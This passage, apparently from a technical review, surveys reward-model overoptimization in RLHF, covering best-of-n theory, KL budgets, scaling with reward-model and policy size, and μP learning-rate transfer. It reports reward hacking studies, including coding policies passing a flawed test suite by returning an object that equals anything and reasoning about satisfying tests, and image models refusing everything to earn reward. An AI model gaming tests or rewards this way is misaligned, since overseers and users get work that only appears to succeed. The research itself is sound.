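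The paper's analysis first assumes that the gold reward has an upper limit and that the reward model's errors are independent of it. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score nearly always comes from a good response, and more samples keep helping. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the gold reward levels off. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is eventually almost certain to be an error, and the gold reward falls back to the average for a randomly chosen response. If the errors instead depend on quality, with the reward model least consistent on bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulated failure of this kind, the reward model still ranked pairs correctly about 83% of the time.

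A developer who measures gold reward at several values of n will want to know whether the first decline is final. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem under which the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, at a point it calls the hacking threshold. Gui and colleagues make a more guarded claim, that the best-of-n curve can have no more turns than a plot of a response's expected gold reward against its rank under the proxy. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe if that plot has a single peak, but if it has several, gold reward could rise again.

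The decline is less common with real reward models than the 2022 curves might suggest. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in two maths sets and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline up to n = 256. One reward model did fail when given only the answers. On the harder set, its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at n = 256 was six percentage points below the peak. Across a wider set of public data, with 32 responses per prompt, failures were rare and all were in code generation. These tests use correctness as the gold reward, and none trains a policy. A trained policy can move much further from its starting point than selection among 256 answers can.

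Developers can also choose a stopping point without fitting a curve. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats reward functions as vectors and uses an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward to derive the furthest point at which no true reward within that angle could have begun to fall. If the proxy is closer to the true reward than the limit assumes, the rule stops too early and gives up some true reward. The rule depends on an accurate limit, which a developer would have to estimate again for each new reward model.

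### Reward-model size and data

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all their proxy reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Multiplying the proxy's size by a fixed factor therefore lowers β by about the same amount each time. Since the best KL budget is exp(2α/β − 2), each such step multiplies the budget by a larger factor than the one before, as in the table above. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

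So a stopping point found against a small reward model is too early for a large one trained on the same data. The policy ends up worse than it could have been, but it is still improving when optimization stops. The danger comes when a developer switches to a smaller, cheaper reward model and keeps a large optimization budget. Ivison and colleagues' finding that a lower λ helped only with their larger reward model is consistent with this.

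More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. The team tested this under reinforcement learning with a 12-million-parameter proxy, and under best-of-n with every combination of size and data. The coefficients did not follow a clean trend as the amount of data increased, so the team had no formula for predicting them.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A reward model that guesses has a validation loss of 0.693. Averaged across sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The proxies needed more distinct examples, and extra training steps did not make up for the shortage. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to improve noticeably on guessing, although Gao and colleagues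 note that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be an artefact of the setup.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and training data. They describe their evidence for this as weak. If it were true, a developer could estimate the likely stopping point from the validation loss, which every reward-model training run already records.

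Later evidence counts against it, at least when the training method changes too. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges to pick the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Reddit votes supplied the gold verdicts. The judges then trained policies by online DPO. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with a lower peak. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also hurt, as when a 4-billion-parameter judge with 79.2% agreement trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 Elo points from peak to finish, compared with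 60 for those trained by direct judges.

On size, though, Raychev and colleagues agree with the 2022 result, and their largest judge was more than three times the size of the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and direct judges, which answered at once, moving from a 4-billion to a 14-billion judge raised the gold rating by about 160 Elo points, enough to win roughly 72% of comparisons. The ratings come from a model in the same family as the judges, and a small check with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment also can't show how far judge size moves the stopping point, because with the direct judges the policy peaked within the last 40 or so of about 460 steps, and some runs may not have reached their true peak.

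Combining several reward models may make the stopping point matter less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) ran PPO for 10,000 steps against ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, with λ = 0.01 and a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. Gold reward stayed close to its best for the whole run, and the paper concludes that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. This is encouraging, but the reward models were tiny by present standards, and the result may not hold for large ones.

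Collecting fresh preferences partway through a run moves the peak too. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds of training, each against a new reward model and each covering an equal share of the distance. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, the gold reward becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The peak then moves to k times the old d, or k² times the old KL. In the example with β = 0.5, two rounds would raise the best total KL from 7.4 to about 30 nats and double the gold reward at the peak. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect it to fail for large k, because each round would be too short for the law to hold.

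### What a nat buys

A KL budget found with one optimization method is a poor guide to the right budget for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak performance and to overoptimize past it.

Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy and only chooses among the samples, so its KL divergence from that policy grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy further at every step, and some of the changes have nothing to do with reward. A change in wording that affects neither the proxy nor the gold reward still adds to the KL divergence. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding very few nats.

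Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward rather than KL. Reinforcement learning at first needs more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but then peaks higher. A developer comparing methods might therefore do better to track the gain in proxy reward than the KL. However, Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that predicted proxy reward well, so proxy reward is a poor basis for a law.

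The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao and colleagues used, is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. It is nearly exact when every response is improbable and n is small enough that the same response rarely comes up twice, as is usually the case for long answers. For a prompt with two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula can also overstate how far best-of-n has moved a model that often repeats the same short answer.

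### When a KL penalty acts like early stopping

To test whether the KL penalty λ does anything that stopping early doesn't, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy at several values of λ. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the λ. A higher λ made the policy and its gold reward level off at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping early.

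If that holds, a stopping point can be translated into a λ. By the bell-curve formula for the optimum, a policy that settles at 7.4 nats needs a λ of about 0.26 times the spread of the proxy reward, and one that settles at 20.1 nats needs about 0.16 times. A developer who keeps the old λ after moving to a better reward model would make the same mistake as one who keeps the old stopping point.

Gao and colleagues warn that they saw some evidence that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They mostly kept PPO's default settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slows drift from the starting policy. In their runs, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that drift, and they did not know why.

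The one visible difference was that the penalized policies earned more proxy reward than the early-stopped policies at the same KL, but no more gold reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the two sets of policies must therefore have learned something different. Policies with the same average gold reward may still behave differently on unusual prompts, and a benchmark average would not reveal this.

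Stronger and more recent evidence against equivalence comes from Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, in which reference resets and a decaying λ both did better than any fixed λ. If only the final KL mattered, the path to it should make no difference. They suggest that the penalty after a reset holds the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved accurate, which a weakening penalty around the original reference policy does not do. More steps between resets also gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward. The 2022 result probably holds for a constant penalty in a setup like Gao and colleagues', but it is a poor guide to penalties that change during the run.

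In Raychev and colleagues' sweep of λ in online DPO, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from about 360 to about 1,120 and the recorded KL from 0.06 to 0.89. Even the lowest λ did not lead to overoptimization within the run, so the sweep shows λ limiting optimization while the gold rating is still rising. The KL figures were smoothed before being saved, and the team does not use them to set a safe divergence.

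### A KL budget from the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues left the effect of data without a formula. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They show that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(K,\ \ln M)}$$

where K is the KL budget and M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model. Below a certain budget the KL limits the gain, and above it the data does.

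In their model, each possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of all responses is relevant. The comparisons show which response has the higher reward in each of M pairs fixed in advance.

A developer with unlimited data and a budget of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), the same ceiling that applied to the KL penalty. Picking the best of N random draws uses roughly ln N nats, so K nats allow a search through roughly e^K responses.

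Now suppose that the KL budget is unlimited but the data is limited. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward. At best, the developer can therefore choose the highest of 2pM draws from a bell curve, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The square root and the logarithm appear because the maximum of a set of bell-curve draws increases slowly as the set grows. Once K passes ln(2pM), any further divergence goes into searching among responses that the developer has no data to tell apart.

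The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. If p is 0.1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the useful budget from 7.6 to 9.9 nats and the ceiling on the gain by about 14%. This budget increase is much smaller than the one from 7.4 to 20.1 nats in the earlier example.

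The figure of 2.3 comes from the ceiling, and Aouad and colleagues prove only a lower value achievable. Their construction picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which gives a full ranking of a much smaller set. The useful budget is then ln(p√(2M)), which grows by only about 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data. For 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, it is 2.6 nats, against the ceiling of 7.6. When the data is plentiful, the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of only √2, but the budget depends on the square of the gain, so the budgets differ by a factor of 2. The theory is a better guide to how the budget should change with data than to how large it should be.

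The theorem also doesn't describe overoptimization itself. Its proxy for each response is the expected gold reward given the data, so optimizing it never lowers the expected gold reward. Past the useful budget, the guaranteed gain levels off. Real reward models are not so well calibrated, and the loss from optimizing too far has to be estimated from a curve like Gao and colleagues'.

Aouad and colleagues took gold scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, using a 4-billion-parameter policy, and compared the responses in pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-n to these responses at many values of n and recorded the highest gold reward. They also reweighted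 the same responses by exp(R/λ), which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, the predicted law, √(ln M), explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. These results clearly rule out fast growth, but they can't separate the predicted law from ln M at this size. When noise flipped about a third of the preference labels, ln M fitted this proxy very slightly better. Without label noise, the predicted law fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. Each fit used ten trained proxies.

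These fits support the predicted height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues did not report a fit for its position, so the rule of 2.3 nats is deduced from the theory and not directly confirmed by their measurements. The theory also doesn't cover how the proxies succeeded. Every test response was new to them, and in the model the data carries no information about a new response. Their gains came from generalizing across similar text, which the model represents only loosely through p. The law may still hold for reasons its proof doesn't capture, but that makes it harder to predict when it will fail.

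Both methods also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy. Best-of-8,192 moves the output distribution at most about 8 nats of KL divergence from that model. PPO needs many more nats for the same gain, so a developer who raises the KL limit for reinforcement learning by 2.3 nats after collecting ten times the data may be raising it too little.

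## Whether the stopping point moves with policy size

Suppose a developer knows the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks for a small policy and wants to train a larger policy against the same reward model. The evidence is mixed on whether the larger policy will peak earlier, as one would expect if a more capable model finds the reward model's errors sooner. In one study, the peak stayed where it was. In another, larger policies peaked later, and in a third they peaked earlier, but only with one kind of judge. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) found that the middle of three sizes did worst.

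These four studies differ in almost everything besides size.

| Study | Policy sizes | Optimizer | Training signal | Gold standard | Axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3, 1.2B and 6B | PPO, best-of-n | one reward model, 12M or 3B | 6B reward model | KL |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Pythia, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | DPO, IPO, SLiC | fixed preference pairs | GPT-4 | KL and share of the data seen |
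| Çağatan and Akgün | Pythia, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | RLOO | reward model built from the policy's own starting model | GPT-4o-mini | KL and steps |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B | online DPO | one 4B judge | 32B judge | steps |

IPO and SLiC train on the same preference pairs as DPO but with a different loss. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others.

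### The same peak at 1.2 and 6 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues optimized both policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, with no KL penalty. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, most visibly with best-of-n. The gold reward of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The two policies also had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, which the researchers read as a measure of how far a policy has exploited the proxy. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

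In the fitted law, the peak's position depends only on the ratio of α to β, so when the gain is smaller but the peak hasn't moved, both coefficients have shrunk by about the same factor.

The result is different when measured in training steps, because the 6-billion policy had covered less KL than the 1.2-billion one after any given number of steps. KL grew roughly with the square of the steps, so a larger policy that had covered half as much KL by a given step would have needed about 1.4 times as many steps to reach the same peak. In that case, a developer who reused the smaller policy's KL budget would have stopped in about the right place, but one who reused its step count would have stopped at half the ideal KL and, by the fitted law, lost about 5% of the gain.

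They offer a hypothesis for why size made no difference. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior (what one believes before seeing evidence) and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy has a better prior because it models the human demonstrations more accurately, but it gets the same evidence from the same reward model. On this view, it is no better at exploiting the reward model's errors.

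This argument relies on a Bayesian result for training with a KL penalty, but these runs had no such penalty. Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping connects the two cases, though Ackermann and colleagues' later results with reference resets show that this doesn't hold for every kind of penalty.

The paper also lists its comparison of policy sizes as a limitation, since testing only two sizes may miss a trend. Even the larger policy was a GPT-3 model, far weaker than any model a developer would align in 2026.

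### Pythia policies that bring their own reward model

The DPO experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, seven values of λ and three sizes of Pythia. The smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. At the same λ, it ended at a much higher KL than the larger two, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately under all three training methods. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO.

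Response length seems to be part of the reason. The team took summaries that each model wrote for held-out posts and measured how well length alone predicted the log-ratio that serves as DPO's implicit reward. Length explained much more of the log-ratio at 1 billion parameters than at 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and more at every size when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or a tight budget, relies on simple features such as length. Those features stop tracking quality once responses move outside the range of the training data.

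These results can be reconciled with the GPT-3 comparison. Under DPO the policy is its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model moves the peak to a higher KL, and that a larger policy alone does not move it. If both grow together, the peak should move later, as it did for Pythia.

In the same runs, the stopping point hardly moves with policy size when measured by training time. At all three sizes, win rates tended to fall after the first quarter of a single pass through the data, or about 180 steps. Each run has only four intermediate checkpoints, so a small shift would not be visible. Each win rate is also based on only 256 prompts, which gives an error of about six percentage points either way.

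Çağatan and Akgün followed nearly the same protocol with the same three Pythia sizes, but used reinforcement learning. Most of their runs replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and does not depend on the reference policy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every size quickly overoptimized. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies trained stably while their KL rose roughly linearly, but the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at similar KL values. It never beat its fine-tuned starting model at any of six bonus weights or at an even lower learning rate.

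They conclude that the KL budget a policy can tolerate depends on the model, and that an objective with no reference policy cannot keep the policy within that budget. The second claim is well supported. As a policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the probabilities of the policy's responses shrink. Even when they cut PPO's limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy still drifted and overoptimized.

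The evidence that size caused the failure is much weaker. Each configuration had a single run, and Çağatan and Akgün say that they cannot fully separate the pattern from run-to-run variance. Size also doesn't easily explain a failure that gets worse between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters and better again by 6.9 billion. A flaw in one reward model might explain it better. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as its policy, so the 2.8-billion runs probably shared a reward model, and its errors would have hurt them all. In the DPO runs, however, Pythia did significantly better at 2.8 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

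Their runs with an ordinary KL penalty are more useful to a developer. Training stayed stable at all three policy sizes with the same λ of 0.05 and learning rate of 10⁻⁶, although the divergence differed by size. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy used only a small KL budget. The stability may only mean that the runs ended before the peak.

### Four Qwen3 policies and one judge

The story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues give the clearest case of larger policies peaking earlier. They trained four Qwen3 policies of different sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge at λ = 0.02 for about 460 steps, roughly one pass through 90,000 prompts. The gold judge rated a sample of stories from every tenth step.

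With a judge that reasoned before answering, the gold ratings of the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of the run. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. The 4-billion run is a typical case of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With that drop, the gold judge would prefer the final policy to the step-320 version in only about 15% of comparisons. The 8-billion policy still had the highest peak of the four, but a developer would have had to stop in the first third of the run to benefit from it.

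Larger policies did not peak earlier when trained with a direct judge of the same size, which gave its verdict without reasoning first. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 420 with a rating of 1,488, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 with a rating of 1,736. The choice of judge mattered more as the policy grew. At 0.6 billion parameters, the direct judge produced a peak rating 35 points lower than the reasoning judge did, a gap small enough to be chance. Its peak rating was 113 points higher at 1.7 billion, 135 higher at 4 billion and 302 higher at 8 billion.

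The exact peak steps are unreliable because each setting had only one run and the ratings are noisy. The rating of one 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, rose from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460. The peaks at steps 130 and 320 are safer to read as "early" and "later" than as exact measurements.

The gold ratings are also open to doubt. The gold judge answers without reasoning, as the direct judges do, and the smaller judges learned from its labels. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that fine-tuned judges revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. If so, the gold judge and the direct judges might make the same mistakes. At the peak of one run with a direct judge, 94% of the 4-billion policy's stories began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. Human readers might have put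 the peak earlier. All of these runs were in creative writing, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

The λ sweep used only a 4-billion-parameter policy with a direct judge. The lowest λ gave the highest gold rating, though 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The sweep ended at step 260, whereas the same pairing of policy and judge had peaked at step 420 in the main comparison, so it gives no information about where the rating would peak at each λ.

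The sweep still matters for the comparison of sizes, because every policy in that comparison trained at λ = 0.02. That value was too high for the 4-billion policy with a direct judge, at least for a short run. The 8-billion policy with a reasoning judge might have needed a higher λ to avoid its early decline, but no run tested this.

### Evidence from images and code

Two studies from 2026 trained policies of several sizes in other domains. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, at 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. The crudest reward checked only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged whether each response was reward hacking, meaning that it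 earned reward without doing the task.

Larger policies hacked the reward less often. The rate was 42.6% at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion, so nearly all of the improvement came by 8 billion. Even the largest policy gave a worse response than its starting model in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also checked the answer against a reference cut the hacking rate at 32 billion to 11.9%. The study did not measure when quality peaked, so it can't show whether the larger policies should have stopped earlier or later.

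The code results point the other way. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes, and the gold reward was the share passed in the complete suite. In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the gold pass rate peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy pass rate rose to 86%. One trick was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. They report that larger models trained on such rewards began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them.

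The difference may depend on how hard the exploit is to find. Refusing every request is easy, so a 2-billion-parameter policy can discover it as readily as a 32-billion-parameter one. Fooling a test suite takes programming skill, so a small policy may never find the trick. If so, a small policy's stopping point is a poor predictor of a large one's whenever the reward has flaws that only the large policy can exploit. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility and noted that earlier experiments in other environments had found phase transitions.

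### Steps or nats

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the peak is measured in steps or in KL. The step at which a policy peaks depends both on how much KL it can accumulate before its gold reward falls and on how quickly it accumulates that KL. Suppose the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies peaked at the same KL, as the GPT-3 result would suggest. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, the 8-billion policy must have had about six times the KL of the 4-billion policy at any given step.

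The stopping point may move with policy size, because all four sizes trained at the same learning rate, and the same rate can change models of different widths by different amounts. But in the GPT-3 runs the larger policy moved more slowly, and the square law comes from PPO without a penalty. The smoothed KL values that Raychev and colleagues kept can't settle the question, and some of them are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be.

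KL is the better measure for transferring a stopping point from one policy size to another, but the transfer is not guaranteed. The 2.8-billion Pythia policy collapsed at divergences where the other two sizes did not. These runs used an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for drifting whether or not the drift improves its responses, so their divergences aren't comparable with those from runs that had a KL penalty. A developer who wants to reuse a KL budget should at least keep the same optimizer and the same kind of regularization.

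### The size of the judge relative to the policy

Another possibility is that the peak depends on the judge's size relative to the policy's. Raychev and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges fit this idea well.

| Judge | Policy | Judge size ÷ policy size | Gold peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8B | 0.5 | about step 130 |
| 4B | 4B | 1 | about step 320 |
| 8B | 4B | 2 | step 460 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 2.4 | near the end |
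| 14B | 4B | 3.5 | step 440 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 6.7 | near the end |

In these runs, a judge at least twice the size of the policy was enough to keep gold reward rising until near the end. With reasoning judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored higher than an 8-billion policy and a 4-billion judge (1,488 against 1,402, averaging the five best ratings of each run). With direct judges, the 8-billion policy and 4-billion judge scored higher (1,645 against 1,513).

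In general, though, the ratio of judge size to policy size doesn't predict when a policy peaks. The 8-billion policy with a 4-billion direct judge had a ratio of 0.5 and peaked at step 450. In the GPT-3 experiments, the 3-billion proxy was 2.5 times the size of the smaller policy and half the size of the larger one, yet the two policies peaked at almost the same KL. The pattern in the table may arise simply because a better judge takes longer to exploit and a stronger policy exploits a weak judge faster. These two effects would produce it even if the ratio itself had no special role.

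### Scale or training recipe

The choice of optimizer alone can change how the hacking rate varies with policy size. Yao and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning methods under an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. With RLOO, the hacking rate stayed at 67–68% from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With GRPO, it stayed between 48% and 53%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion to 45.5% at 8 billion. A developer choosing the method with the least hacking would have picked GRPO at 2 billion parameters, but DAPO had a slightly lower rate at 8 billion.

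A trend across policy sizes under one optimizer may disappear under another. The four main studies used different optimizers, so some of their disagreement could come from that choice rather than from a real difference in how size matters.

The judge's training recipe matters at least as much as policy size. For the Qwen3 policies, replacing a reasoning judge with a direct one removed the early peak at 8 billion parameters, even with the same policies, prompts and judge size. The cause is unclear because the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the direct ones by supervised fine-tuning.

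The judges' training data may also matter. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on responses that a policy had written, while the Qwen3 judges learned from human-written stories and then judged a model's. Any policy's stories would be unfamiliar to these judges, and a larger policy may have been better at finding stories that they overrated.

### Refreshing the judge

All of the experiments above kept the training signal fixed for the whole run. Under the 2022 law, retraining the reward model on fresh preferences partway through should move the peak later.

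If the GPT-3 result holds, policies of different sizes could follow the same refresh schedule, measured in nats. The Qwen3 results suggest that each size needs its own schedule, at least with a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy would need a new judge before step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy could wait until about step 300, and the two smaller policies could keep the original judge for the whole run.

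Retraining the reasoning judge at step 100, on stories the 8-billion policy had just written, would also help to explain the early peak. If the policy peaked early because its stories were unfamiliar to the judge, the peak should move much later. If the policy was good at finding errors in any judge of that size, retraining would delay the fall in the gold rating by perhaps another hundred steps. In the second case, a larger policy would need a larger judge or more frequent retraining, and a schedule tuned on a smaller policy would retrain the judge too rarely.

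## Learning rates and activation coefficients, whose units change with model width

Raychev and colleagues used the same learning rate for all four Qwen3 policies, but a given learning rate can move a wide network much further per step than a narrow one. Width is the number of values each layer holds for every token, and it usually grows with parameter count. Coefficients that researchers apply to a model's internal values have a similar problem, because the size of those values differs between models.

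### Why a wide network takes bigger steps

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Standard initialization scales the weights down to offset this growth, so the sum starts out about the same size at any width. Training then shifts the weights together in whatever direction lowers the loss. These shifts don't cancel, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the width.

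Adam, a standard optimizer, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and inputs of typical size 1, one step can shift a unit's weighted sum of inputs by about 0.026 if the unit has 256 inputs and by about 0.41, sixteen times as much, if it has 4,096.

Lingle (2024) measured how this affects pretraining in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better) of language models with standard initialization and one learning rate for all weights.

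| Width | Learning rate 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** |
| 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 |

Each time the width quadrupled, the best learning rate fell by a factor of four. The best value at width 2,048 was the lowest Lingle tried, so the true optimum may be lower. Using the narrowest model's best learning rate on the widest model would give a loss of 7.2, which means training had in effect failed.

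Lowering the learning rate as the network widens avoids the failure but doesn't give the best result. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tensor Programs V* that a training step changes a model's word embeddings (vectors that represent input tokens) by the same amount at any width. A cut large enough to steady the other layers therefore leaves the embeddings almost untrained.

### Maximal update parametrization

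Maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each group of weights its own scaling rule so that every layer's internal values change by about the same amount per step, whatever the model's width. The rules for training with Adam are as follows.

| Quantity | Standard practice | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of embeddings and biases | same at any width | same at any width |
| Learning rate of hidden weights | same at any width | falls as 1/width |
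| Learning rate of output weights | same at any width | falls as 1/width |
| Starting variance of hidden weights | falls as 1/width | falls as 1/width |
| Starting variance of output weights | falls as 1/width | falls as 1/width² |
| Divisor of attention scores | square root of the head's width | the head's width |

A very small network shows why the rules work. It has one input, one output and a hidden layer of width w, with input weights U and output weights V. If the input is 1, one step of plain gradient descent changes the output by

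$$\theta\,(U\cdot U + V\cdot V) + \theta^2\,U\cdot V$$

where θ depends on the training example and the loss. Under standard initialization, U·U is about w and V·V is about 1. At θ = 0.01, the step therefore moves the output by about 2.6 at width 256 and by about 82 at width 8,192. For plain gradient descent, μP starts V with a variance of 1/w², divides its learning rate by w and multiplies the learning rate of U by w. The first two terms then come to about θ each, so the output moves by about 0.02 at either width.

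μP doesn't say what the learning rate should be at any particular width. It says only how to change a value that already works at another. The procedure is to set up both models in μP, search for the best settings on the small one and copy them to the large one.

Yang and colleagues tried this on a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They searched for settings on a version of width 256, with about 40 million parameters, using 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model trained with the settings they found had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original GPT-3 settings, and it performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of this gain may have other causes. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the new model trained at higher numerical precision because it had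 often diverged at the lower one.

Their test on BERT, an older family of language models, is cleaner. They searched for settings once, on a 13-million-parameter model, and used them for versions with 110 million and 350 million parameters. Both slightly outperformed models trained with published settings, and the search took about as much compute as pretraining the larger one once. When they copied settings the usual way, without μP, training diverged at both sizes.

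Rescaling only the learning rate is not enough. If one setting has the wrong scale, the best values of the others shift to compensate, and they shift further as the network widens. In post-training, a learning rate that is too high for a large policy makes it drift faster, so a search over λ may favour a high value that mainly compensates for the learning rate. That λ would seem to be a property of the larger policy, but it would be wrong once the learning rate was corrected.

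### Tests up to 10 billion parameters

The GPT-3 result showed that the copied settings worked well, but not that they were the best for the large model. Lingle tested this by sweeping the learning rate for μP models with 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters. The same base learning rate was best at all four sizes, on a grid with values spaced a factor of four apart.

| Parameters | Base learning rate 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁴ |
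|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

At 10 billion parameters, a learning rate four times too high would have raised the loss by only 0.002. On a finer grid, with steps of a factor of two, the best learning rate did drift slightly with width.

In smaller experiments, the transfer failed when the normalization layers had trainable scaling factors. Transfer from the narrowest model also failed when attention scores used the standard divisor, but higher precision and averaging over three runs restored it. These failures suggest that noise in very small models can hide the right value.

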